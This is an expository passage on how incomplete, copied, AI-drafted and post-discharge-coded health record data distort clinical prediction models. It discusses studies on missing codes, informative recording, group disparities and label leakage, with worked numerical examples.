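Another patient had already had a procedure on the bile ducts, but the note listed it as planned for that day. The entry would have been correct a day earlier, so copying the previous day's plan could have produced the error, though Treloar and colleagues did not trace how each error arose. Clinicians often copy an old note and edit it, which saves time but can keep outdated facts in the record. In a study of metastatic breast cancer, Umashankar and colleagues describe duplicate and incorrect entries that clinicians carry forward in this way.

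Copying text from earlier notes causes a particular problem for models that follow a patient over time. If "nauseous" appears in five consecutive daily notes, the patient may have felt sick for five days, or a doctor may have written the word once and copied it four times. If a doctor had copied Mrs. Hale's Monday history into a Tuesday note, that note would still list her pain as 7 out of 10, even though the nurse had already written that it had resolved.

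### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. In principle, this could make notes more reliable when they say a patient denied a symptom, because a scribe that used only the conversation would not record answers to questions nobody asked.

Scribes can also invent findings. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, mostly in August 2026. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived a strict check by AI reviewers. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

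None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they made up. Excluding errors of this kind, the rate was 24.8%. A physician reviewed nine of the errors rejected by the strict check and judged all nine to be genuine, so the check probably left out some real errors.

The error rate depends heavily on the standard for counting errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of sentences contained invented content. If such errors occurred at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰).

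Doctors at the University of California, Davis, also found omissions to be common when they rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes in the summer of 2024 (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. About 5% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

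These error rates are for drafts, which doctors may correct before signing. But doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. Some of these needed no changes, since the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated.

It is less clear whether AI drafts are worse than clinicians' own notes. The Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standardised visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), blinded raters gave the human notes higher scores in every case. However, those clinicians could concentrate on writing because they had no patient to look after. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same real appointments, and the AI drafts scored higher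 overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40) and were more thorough, though slightly less accurate.

A scribe that relies on sound also can't record what a clinician sees or feels but doesn't say aloud. Mrs. Hale's nurse knew she needed an arm and a frame because the nurse was holding her up. Unless one of them mentioned it, an AI-drafted note would omit the most important change of her stay.

### Diagnoses checked by specialists

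Patients can report symptoms, but they usually can't judge whether a diagnosis is right. Chuang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?*, compared coded and written diagnoses of gum disease with the judgement of two specialists. The data came from 4,542 visits to two American academic dental centres in 2021. The specialists reviewed the charts of a sample of patients, including X-rays and gum measurements, and agreed on a diagnosis for each patient.

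| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a coded diagnosis | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Visits with a diagnosis in the notes | 84.5% | 34.7% |
| Visits with neither | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Coded diagnoses that matched the specialists' | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| Written diagnoses that matched the specialists' | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| Code and note gave the same stage, where both existed | 88% | 77% |

Neither format was consistently more complete. The notes were slightly more accurate at both centres, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The notes had a clearer advantage on weighted κ, which gives more weight to larger errors in disease stage. They scored 0.51 and 0.57 at the two centres, compared with 0.36 and 0.32 for the codes.

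The codes and notes agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the specialists. At the first centre, 55.5% of the coded diagnoses were wrong by the specialists' standard, but code and note differed in only 12% of visits that had both. If those rates held for the same visits, code and note would give the same wrong stage in at least 43% of them. This is probably because the same clinician usually makes both entries and so repeats a mistaken judgement. A developer who checks codes against notes would miss these errors, and so would most of the chart reviews.

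When the code and the note differed, the code gave the milder stage in 67.9% of cases. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the record is "systematically milder than the disease". However, they did not check which entry was right in these cases, so their result shows only that codes tended to be milder than notes.

Gum disease may also be an unusually hard test. Dentistry had introduced a new staging system only a few years earlier, and dentists may still have been learning it. The software that extracted diagnoses from the notes also made some mistakes. The 50% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to diagnoses such as heart attack, which doctors can confirm with a blood test.

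### What a model takes from unreliable notes

Notes contain much more about symptoms, causes and functioning than coded records do, but some of that content was never based on questioning or examining the patient. This content is hard for a model to identify because research databases generally store notes as plain text, without marking which sentences the doctor typed and which came from a template, an earlier note or an AI scribe.

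A model may still make good predictions from unreliable text. If doctors tend to use the full template for patients who look well, "all other systems negative" could predict a good outcome even when nobody asked about those systems. But the model would depend on the doctors' writing habits. When a hospital changes its template or introduces an AI scribe, the phrase could become more or less common without any change in the patients. Developers would need to test the model again after such a change.

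They can also give some parts of a note more weight than others. A statement about the main complaint, or about something the writer did with the patient, is usually better evidence than one item in a long list of symptoms the patient denies. For example, someone who writes "Needed my arm and a frame to reach the bathroom" probably did help the patient walk.

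## How missing entries distort a risk estimate

A patient may have a symptom, deny having it, or never have been asked about it. Diagnosis codes reduce these three possibilities to two, because a symptom is either coded or not. In the codes, a patient who denied being breathless looks the same as one who was never asked, or one who was breathless but whose coder left the symptom out.

Researchers often read a missing code as "no". *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that every patient then has a yes or no for, say, a past heart attack, although some of the answers may be wrong. When a blood pressure reading is missing, researchers can at least see that it is missing.

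### How much a missing code lowers the probability

Let π be the share of patients who have the symptom, se the sensitivity of the code and sp its specificity. Patients without a code come from two groups. Some have the symptom but no code, and their share of all patients is π(1 − se). The others correctly have no code, and their share is (1 − π)sp. The probability that a patient without a code has the symptom is therefore:

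P(symptom | no code) = π(1 − se) / [π(1 − se) + (1 − π)sp]

Suppose 30% of patients are breathless, and the code for breathlessness has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are breathless, and 180 of them have no code. Of the other 700, 686 have no code. So 180 of the 866 patients without a code are breathless, and a missing code lowers the probability of breathlessness only from 30% to 21%. If the sensitivity were 90%, just 30 breathless patients would lack a code, and the probability would fall to 4% (30 of 716).

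The formula also matches a chart review of Utah patients tested for COVID-19. For fever, it gives 59%, the same share that the reviewers found among patients with no fever code.

The 21% in the invented example is an average over very different patients. Suppose 500 of the 866 denied being breathless when a doctor asked, but 10 of those 500 (2%) were breathless anyway. The remaining 366 would include 170 breathless patients (46%). A model that has only the codes must treat all 866 alike, whereas a model that also had the denials could assign a probability of 2% to the patients who denied being breathless and 46% to the rest.

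Sometimes a missing entry is more likely to mean "yes" than "no". *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes an American healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to official figures, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. The provider's figure was probably lower because many people got their vaccine at a pharmacy or a stadium. If the provider's patients were typical of the region and every recorded vaccination was real, between 59% and 84% of the adults with no entry had been vaccinated.

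### Two kinds of omission with opposite effects

Missing codes also change how strongly a symptom appears to predict an outcome. Suppose that 20% of the breathless patients in the same group of 1,000 deteriorate, compared with 5% of the rest. Breathless patients then have four times the risk of the others.

If coders are equally likely to omit breathlessness whether or not the patient later deteriorates, the code is a weaker predictor than the symptom, because the 180 breathless patients without a code raise the risk in the group that appears free of the symptom. But doctors may document breathlessness more carefully when a patient looks ill. If 80% of the breathless patients who later deteriorate get a code, compared with 30% of the other breathless patients, the overall sensitivity is still 40%, but the code appears to be a stronger predictor than the symptom.

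| What the risk is based on | Risk if present | Risk if absent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symptom itself | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| The code, with omissions unrelated to the outcome | 18.4% | 8.1% | 2.3 |
| The code, with fewer omissions in patients who deteriorate | 36.3% | 5.3% | 6.8 |

A chart review that reports only an overall sensitivity of 40% can't show which of these patterns a hospital has. To find out, reviewers would need to calculate sensitivity separately for patients with and without the outcome.

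Unrelated omissions can weaken some associations and strengthen others. When a model has several predictors, some of the weight of a poorly recorded one can shift to another. If breathlessness often goes uncoded, for example, a model may give more weight to oxygen treatment, which many breathless patients receive.

### Blood in the urine and other warning signs of cancer

British general practice provides a real example of omissions that depend on the outcome. In *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*, Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016) studied 4,915 patients with bladder cancer and 3,635 with pancreatic cancer. They matched each patient with up to five controls, who were people of the same age, sex and practice without the cancer. They then searched records from the year before the diagnosis for three symptoms.

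Most of these practices used software that required doctors to choose a code before typing a comment. For example, the code could be "telephone call" while the comment mentioned haematuria (blood in the urine). Researchers routinely received the codes but rarely the comments. For this study, the database's staff searched the comments for the symptoms and gave the researchers each match with the three words on either side. A program removed denials such as "no visible haematuria", and two general practitioners helped settle unclear cases.

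Visible blood in the urine was recorded only in the comments for 18% of the bladder-cancer patients who had it (556 of 3,147) and 42% of the controls who had it (140 of 336). The codes therefore missed the symptom in a much larger share of the patients whose bleeding did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

The likelihood ratio, which is the share of cancer patients with a symptom divided by the share of controls with it, shows how missing entries affect the estimated risk. In the codes alone, 2,591 of 4,915 cancer patients (52.7%) and 196 of 21,718 controls (0.90%) had a record of blood in their urine, a ratio of about 58. Adding the comments raises the shares to 64.0% and 1.55%, which lowers the ratio to about 41. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of cancer before the symptom is known gives the odds afterwards, which convert into the positive predictive value (PPV).

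| Symptom and cancer | Only in comments, cancer patients | Only in comments, controls | Likelihood ratio, codes → with comments | PPV, codes → with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood in urine, bladder | 18% | 42% | 58 → 41 | 4.0% → 2.9% |
| Jaundice, pancreatic | 30% | 68% | 499 → 229 | 12.8% → 6.3% |
| Abdominal pain, pancreatic | 22% | 29% | 7.8 → 7.2 | 0.23% → 0.21% |
| Abdominal pain, bladder | 30% | 28% | 1.8 → 1.9 | 0.14% → 0.14% |

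The published PPVs for blood in the urine imply starting odds of about 0.0007. The odds stated in the paper are slightly lower, at 0.0006, and would give PPVs of 3.4% and 2.4%. The relative drop is much the same with either figure. The jaundice estimate is less certain because only 10 controls had a code for jaundice.

The codes missed nearly a third of the patients with abdominal pain, whose symptom was recorded only in the comments. The share missed was about the same for bladder cancer patients and controls, so adding the comments barely changed the estimated link between abdominal pain and bladder cancer.

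Price and colleagues conclude that doctors code the symptoms they think are significant and type the others in comments. The results for cancers unrelated to the symptom support this. Among patients with blood in their urine, 49% of those who turned out to have pancreatic cancer had the symptom recorded only in the comments, compared with 38% of their controls. For bladder cancer, this was more common among the controls.

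Repeat visits may also be part of the explanation. A patient counted as missed only if every mention of the symptom was in a comment. In the bladder-cancer data, 37% of all mentions were in comments, so a patient with one mention had roughly a 37% chance of being missed, and a patient with two independent mentions had about a 14% chance. If patients with cancer went back to the doctor more often, the codes would miss fewer of them even if doctors recorded every visit the same way. The likelihood ratio would be too high whether the difference came from repeat visits or from how doctors recorded them.

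The error may have little effect on care, since visible blood in the urine already prompts investigation. The corrected PPV is also close to the 3% at which English guidance recommends referral for suspected cancer. But the same bias can affect vaguer symptoms. Price and colleagues cite a study of breathlessness and wheeze before a diagnosis of heart or lung disease. In the coded data, 30% of patients and 6% of controls had one of these symptoms recorded, a ratio of 5. Adding free text raised these figures to 62% and 25%, which halved the ratio to 2.5.

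### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Doctors' judgement also affects which tests a patient has and when, so the existence of an entry is itself a clue to the patient's health. Researchers call this informative recording. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured it in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, using 272 types of laboratory test to predict whether patients would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result.

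Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with a lower one. Cholesterol tests were among the 22, since doctors often order them at routine check-ups. The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test of the same kind). For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%).

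Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

These comparisons included both inpatients and people attending clinics, and that difference in setting explained some of the effect of the hour of the test. Timing would probably add less to an early-warning model, because its patients are all in hospital. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately kept their models simple, with one type of test in each, so the result doesn't mean that a full model should ignore laboratory values.

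Developers who keep only patients with plenty of data would exclude healthy patients more often than sick ones, because sicker patients tend to have more data recorded. In a sample of 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic, *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

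#### Why filling the gaps may not help

*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be, using the example of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Staff measured lactate on the first day in 50.6% of 11,362 intensive care stays. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of those without one.

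Delord trained a model on the patients with a lactate result, using only routine information such as age, heart rate, a coma score and common blood tests. The model predicted that 12.3% of the patients without a lactate result would die, about two percentage points more than actually did. Routine information therefore accounted for most of the eight-point difference in death rates. But among patients who were similar on these measures, those whose doctors ordered a lactate test were still more likely to die.

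Developers often fill such gaps by imputation, which estimates a missing value from similar patients who have one. Delord tried this with lactate, and the model still overestimated the death rate by two percentage points. Imputation gave untested patients the same lactate levels as similar tested patients, who were probably sicker.

Selective testing causes this error when staff respond to signs of illness that are not in the model. If the decision to test depends only on information already in the model, the model can account for it. Delord found that patients on a ventilator were more likely to have a lactate test, even after adjusting for the routine information. In simulations, choosing patients for testing based only on the model's own predictors caused no error, while choosing them based on other signs of illness caused an error of about five points.

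### Patients whose symptoms staff record less often

Recording can also differ between groups of patients. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients. In both groups, 30% are breathless, and 20% of the breathless patients and 5% of the rest deteriorate, so 95 patients in each group deteriorate. Staff record a code for breathlessness for 80% of the breathless patients in group A but only 20% in group B, perhaps because patients in group B more often need an interpreter. A model trained on both groups receives only the code, so it estimates a risk of 20% for patients with a code and 7.6% for those without.

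| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 95 | 95 |
| Number the model predicts | 106 | 84 |
| Patients with a code | 240 | 60 |
| Deteriorating patients with a code | 48 | 12 |

Groups A and B are equally ill, but the model gives group B lower predicted risks. If the hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, nurses will reach 51% of the patients who deteriorate in group A and 13% of those in group B.

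Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found this pattern with family history of bowel cancer. They studied 77,836 adults in the southern United States, who reported their family history in a survey. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% compared with 4.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of Black participants developed bowel cancer within ten years. The main analysis combined "don't know" with "no", as a table that allows only "yes" or "no" would.

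A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% in White participants but made no difference in Black participants. A model without race as an input underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When the model could weight family history differently by race, Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. The overall AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so a developer who checked only that number could have missed the problem.

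Other differences between the groups, such as access to screening, may have contributed, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for income, education and insurance. Family history also remained more predictive for White participants when "don't know" was a separate category. Some "no" answers may therefore have been wrong too, and marking unknown answers would not correct them.

*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* reports that two large American health systems had less family history on file for patients from racial and ethnic minorities. An algorithm that used family history to find patients who might need specialist services flagged a disproportionate number of White and English-speaking patients.

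Cost can have the same effect as race or language. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) compared the conditions that 134,513 Americans reported with those in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the record was more likely to lack the condition if the patient had put off care or struggled to afford it. Among patients who reported high blood pressure, for example, it was missing from the records of 47% of those who had these problems and 41% of the others.

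The researchers then built a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes. It caught 66.4% of cases among patients with good access to care, 58.2% among those who struggled with costs and 57.0% among those who delayed care. Adding the conditions that patients reported themselves raised the rate for those who struggled with costs from 58.2% to 69.4%. There were only about 310 new cases across all the groups, so the size of these gaps is less certain than the paper's narrow margins of error suggest. But one would expect this improvement if missing entries caused part of the gap.

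### When the missing entry is the outcome

A developer can look for errors like these by comparing predicted with actual outcomes in each group, but that check fails if the outcomes are missing too. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Label Is Not the Disease* by using UK Biobank, a research project that tested participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among the 186,449 people in the study, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range had no diagnosis or treatment for the condition on record. The same was true of 32% of those with poor kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia.

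Jeong and colleagues trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood tests, then used each model to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. When 10% of these people could be tested, the models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than the models trained on blood tests. Some mild abnormalities may not have needed a diagnosis, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the gap for anaemia grew to 48% when only more severe cases were counted.

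Choosing a model by how well it predicts later diagnoses can worsen the distortion from missing entries. Among the anaemia models, the one that best predicted who would get a diagnosis within five years was the worst at identifying who already had anaemia. It had partly learned which patients doctors would recognise as anaemic.

Disadvantaged groups don't always have worse records. In UK Biobank, people with unrecorded anaemia were more likely to get a diagnosis within five years if they lived in the most deprived areas (by 11 percentage points) or were not White (by 14 points). Developers therefore need to measure how recording differs between groups for each condition, instead of assuming which group has worse records.

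Records can also miss a disease in low-risk people because doctors test them for it less often. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, studied kidney disease in British records. Doctors test people with diabetes for it far more often than people without. They estimated how many people without diabetes would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often. That number was 1.55 times what an ordinary model predicted and 1.01 times what their corrected model predicted. These extra diagnoses can't be observed, so the comparison depends on their assumptions about testing and how the disease progresses.

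### Why incomplete records can still predict well

A model can make good predictions from incomplete records if the relationship between the entries and the outcome stays the same. In the example where doctors coded breathlessness more often in patients who later deteriorated, patients with the code had a 36% risk of deteriorating. That figure is too high for breathless patients in general, but it is correct for patients with the code as long as doctors keep coding the same way.

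Gaps in the record can help a model predict risk. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested ways of predicting bloodstream infections in patients with a central line, a tube placed in a large vein. Including indicators of which values were missing generally worked better than filling them in with estimates. One possible reason is that patients with fewer measurements were less ill.

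This works only while staff keep recording in the same way. Suppose the hospital introduces a form that asks every patient about breathlessness, which raises the code's sensitivity from 40% to 90%, both for patients who later deteriorate and for those who don't. The records are now more accurate and the patients are no sicker, but the number with a code more than doubles, from 134 to 284. The old model's predictions get worse because it still assigns each coded patient a risk of 36%. It predicts about 103 deteriorations among them, but only about 55 occur.

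Zhou and colleagues show mathematically that the best way to predict an outcome stays the same when the amount of missing data changes, as long as the record distinguishes "missing" from "no" and the gaps are random or depend only on information that is always recorded. They also show that if missing values look like "no", a model trained in one hospital can predict risk less accurately in another hospital than simply assigning every patient the average risk would.

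In the simplest example, two columns hold the same fact. One hospital nearly always fills in the first column, and the other nearly always fills in the second. A simple linear model trained at one hospital therefore relies on a column that is almost empty at the other. A more flexible model performed well here because it could use whichever column was filled, but it did much worse than a locally trained model when the columns held different facts.

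Zhou and colleagues also devised a correction based on how often each entry appears at the two hospitals. It worked in simulations but not on real intensive care records. For one hospital, a model trained on its own patients had an AUROC of 0.713, and a model from another hospital had 0.593. The corrected versions had 0.540 and 0.555. The correction assumes that gaps are random and that the hospitals have similar patients, and neither assumption was likely to be true.

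Stable recording is also not enough if the entries only reflect what staff already suspect, as with Mrs. Hale's physiotherapy order or sepsis scores that depend on clinicians' orders. If the hospital later ordered physiotherapy for everyone over 75, her order would show little more than that she was over 75.

Developers can watch for such changes by tracking how often each entry appears. But if the share of patients with a breathlessness code rises from 13% to 28%, the rise alone can't show whether more patients are breathless or staff are recording breathlessness more often. Someone would have to read a sample of notes from before and after the change.

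## Audits of models that were given codes assigned after discharge

Final diagnosis codes leave out a lot, but they can also include information that a model should not have, because coders assign them after discharge, when the outcome of the stay is known. Using them to predict an event during the same stay causes leakage, which means the model is trained or tested on information that would not exist yet when staff need the prediction.

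### Predicting death from the final codes

Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital almost entirely from the diagnosis codes for the same stay, to show how much final codes can reveal about the outcome. The models used no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The data covered 422,534 hospital stays by 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and they tested the models on patients who were not in the training data.

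All three kinds of model scored very highly. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, which gives each code a weight and adds up the weights, and 0.971 and 0.973 for two methods that combine many decision trees. These scores were higher than those of published models that also used many other kinds of data from the record.

The codes with the most weight help explain why. Each odds ratio below is how many times higher the odds of death were for patients with the code, after allowing for their other codes.

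| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain, with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
| Temporary loss of vision | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Acute sinusitis of the cheek | 37 | 12 to 112 |

A code for brain death records much the same event as the death a model is meant to predict. A palliative care code often means that staff had already concluded the patient was dying. In one of the tree-based models, the most important code was for a do-not-resuscitate order.

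Some of the other codes are harder to explain. Sinusitis rarely kills anyone, so its high odds ratio may come from a few patients who had it but died of something else. The code for an injury to the surface of the eye ranked 17th in one tree-based model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. But the ranking doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk, and unconscious patients can also injure their eyes when their eyelids don't close fully.

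The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.976 came from leakage. Some final codes record facts that doctors knew on the first day, such as advanced cancer, and these would also help a model without leakage. To measure the leakage, Ramadan and colleagues would have needed a second model restricted to diagnoses already on file at admission, which they did not build. It is also slightly unclear which inputs they used, because their preprint lists age and sex alongside the codes and the published paper does not. Both versions report the same scores to two decimal places.

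The paper also reports two death counts that don't match. The abstract gives 8,573 patients who died (4.7%), and the results give 8,417 stays that ended in death (2.0%). The percentages differ mostly because the average patient had 2.3 stays, but the counts should be the same because a patient can die in only one stay. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 156, which is less than 2% of the deaths and would hardly change the AUROC.

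### What the model would know at each hour

Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. The hours in this table are invented.

| Hour | What happens | Diagnoses staff could have entered by then | Diagnoses in the final codes |
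|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient arrives in pain | Abdominal pain | Appendicitis, septic shock, cardiac arrest |
| 8 | Scan shows appendicitis | Abdominal pain, appendicitis | The same three |
| 36 | Blood pressure collapses | Abdominal pain, appendicitis, septic shock | The same three |
| 110 | Heart stops and patient dies | All four | The same three |

A model that has the final codes will give this patient a very high risk at hour 1. In a test on old records, that counts as a correct prediction made more than four days ahead. On a real ward, no patient has final codes until after discharge, so a model that used only these codes would give every current patient the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

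The final codes also omit abdominal pain, the only thing the doctor knew at the start, because the appendicitis explains it. As with chest pain, the code for unexplained abdominal pain mostly goes to patients in whom nobody found a serious cause. A model trained on final codes could therefore learn to associate this code with low risk. If a hospital then gave the model a live list of diagnoses, the model might underestimate this patient's risk at hour 1.

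### How common the mistake is

Ramadan and colleagues also searched for published prediction models that used MIMIC data, starting with the papers that had the most citations per year. They stopped at 100 models, 92 of which predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay. Thirty-seven of those 92 models (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs.

The 40% figure comes from prominent papers, so the rate among all MIMIC studies could be higher or lower. Ramadan and colleagues also did not rebuild the 37 models, so their audit does not show how much the codes inflated each model's score. A model that uses a code for cardiac arrest to predict death could be worthless, while one that uses a final code for diabetes alongside dozens of laboratory values may score only slightly too high.

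These researchers could have found the problem in the documentation. The first of the "important considerations" on MIMIC's page for the older MIMIC-III database is that the codes come from billing at the end of the hospital stay. The lack of times in MIMIC-IV's table should also have made them cautious.

Sometimes a later processing step adds a time to the codes, which hides the fact that they were assigned after discharge. reprodicu's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT*, the working notes of a project that converts intensive care databases to a shared format, describes dating MIMIC's codes to the end of each intensive care stay. Suppose a patient leaves intensive care on day 3 and has a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward on day 9. The converted data would date the cardiac arrest code to day 3, so a researcher who removed everything dated after day 4 would still keep it.

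### When the code is the outcome

Researchers also use final codes as labels. The timing is less of a problem for labels, because they are supposed to record what happens after the prediction. But if coders miss many cases, the model learns to predict which patients are given the code rather than which patients have the disease.

*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo et al., 2024) measured how many cases codes miss. It compared codes with test results for seven conditions that a blood test can define, such as high potassium. The data covered 59,298 stays at a children's hospital in Toronto, plus 24,639 stays by children and 159,985 by adults at Stanford in California.

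On average, the codes had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98%. The published counts also set an upper limit on sensitivity for each condition. In Toronto, for example, 1,939 stays had a moderately or severely high potassium level, but only 38 stays had a code for high potassium. Even if all 38 codes were correct, sensitivity could be no higher than 2%. The table gives these limits for moderate or severe abnormalities, and then the odds of an abnormal test and of a code for children at Stanford compared with children in Toronto.

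| Condition | Highest possible sensitivity, Toronto children | Stanford children | Stanford adults | Odds of abnormal test, Stanford vs Toronto | Odds of code, Stanford vs Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 2% | 31% | 51% | 1.4 | 18.4 |
| Low platelets | 5% | 91% | 53% | 1.4 | 14.8 |
| Anaemia | 6% | 45% | 34% | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| Low blood sugar | 10% | 35% | 19% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Acute kidney injury | 11% | 73% | 83% | 2.1 | 15.1 |
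| Low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) | 23% | 67% | 55% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Low sodium | 44% | 77% | 35% | 2.5 | 4.2 |

The two groups of children had fairly similar test results, but Stanford was far more likely to code them. Guo et al. suggest that coding practices may differ between Canada and the United States, and that the way each hospital's data reached the research database may also have contributed to the difference.

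A missing code is not always an error, because the coding rules exclude some abnormal results and a potassium reading can be falsely high if blood cells burst in the sample. But these reasons would have to apply far more often in Toronto than at Stanford to explain a gap this large.

#### Learning who gets coded

A model trained on codes estimates the probability of a code, not of the disease. If r is a patient's true risk, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the code for patients like this one, then:

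P(code) = se × r + (1 − sp) × (1 − r)

If the codes' sensitivity and specificity are the same for all patients, the model's predicted risks will usually be too low, but it will still rank patients in the right order. The order can change when sensitivity varies. Suppose 10% of patients on one ward develop kidney injury and coders record 60% of cases, while on another ward 20% develop it and coders record 5%. With no false codes, a model would learn a risk of 6% for the first ward and 1% for the second, even though patients on the second are twice as likely to develop kidney injury.

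Guo et al. found that children's units at Stanford with more abnormal results also tended to have more codes, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.36. Knowing which ward a child in Toronto was on could therefore help a model predict the code without helping it much to predict the disease.

Differences in coding can also make a model look wrong when it is tested at another hospital. Stanford coded acute kidney injury in 4.6% of children's stays and Toronto in 0.3%. A Stanford model tested against Toronto's codes would seem to predict about 15 times too many cases. Measured by blood tests, moderate or severe kidney injury was only about twice as common at Stanford (6.3% compared with 2.8%).

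Developers can avoid some of these problems by defining the label from the test result, but they should use the same cut-off everywhere. When each hospital applied its own normal range, low platelets were more common in Toronto (18.0% of stays) than among children at Stanford (15.6%). With one cut-off for both, Toronto's figure fell to 11.9%, below Stanford's, which didn't change. Test results still miss cases in patients who weren't tested, and Toronto ordered fewer tests per day.

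### Which codes are safe to use as inputs

Whether a code is safe to use in a prediction depends on when it entered the record. Ramadan and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that staff know about lasting conditions coded at earlier visits, such as diabetes. The final code for a broken leg is not safe, even if a doctor can see the break when the patient arrives, because the code does not exist yet at that point.

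| Possible input for a prediction during the stay | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a lasting condition from an earlier visit | Usually | It was on file before this stay began |
| Problem-list entry with a date before the prediction | Usually | The date shows when staff entered it, though it may be out of date |
| Final code from this stay for an injury that was obvious on arrival | No | Staff knew about the injury, but the code came later |
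| Final code from this stay marked present on admission | No | The coder adds the mark after choosing the codes |
| Final code from this stay for a complication | No | It may reveal the outcome |

For Mrs. Hale, a model could use a code for high blood pressure from a visit last year. It could not use the code for chest pain (R07.9) from her current stay, because that code is assigned after discharge, even though she complained of chest pain when she arrived. To include her chest pain in a prediction made on Monday evening, a developer needs an entry recorded by then, such as a coded chief complaint.

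Ramadan and colleagues warn that hospitals may edit even the codes from earlier stays during disputes with insurers. Coding can also take several days, so if a patient returns soon after going home, the codes from the previous stay may not be ready.

### Rebuilding the record as it stood

A developer can expose leakage by rebuilding each patient's record as it stood at the moment of prediction:

1. Choose the moment before looking at the results, for example 20:00 on the first day.
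2. Find out when each entry became visible to staff, using the time when the system stored it.
3. Remove everything that became visible later, and restore the old value of any entry that somebody has since changed.
4. Test the model again on what is left.

At 20:00 on Monday, Mrs. Hale's rebuilt record would contain her first vital signs, the troponin order and her dose of pantoprazole. It would include her first troponin result only if the laboratory had released it by then. It would not contain the second result, the physiotherapy order or either diagnosis code.

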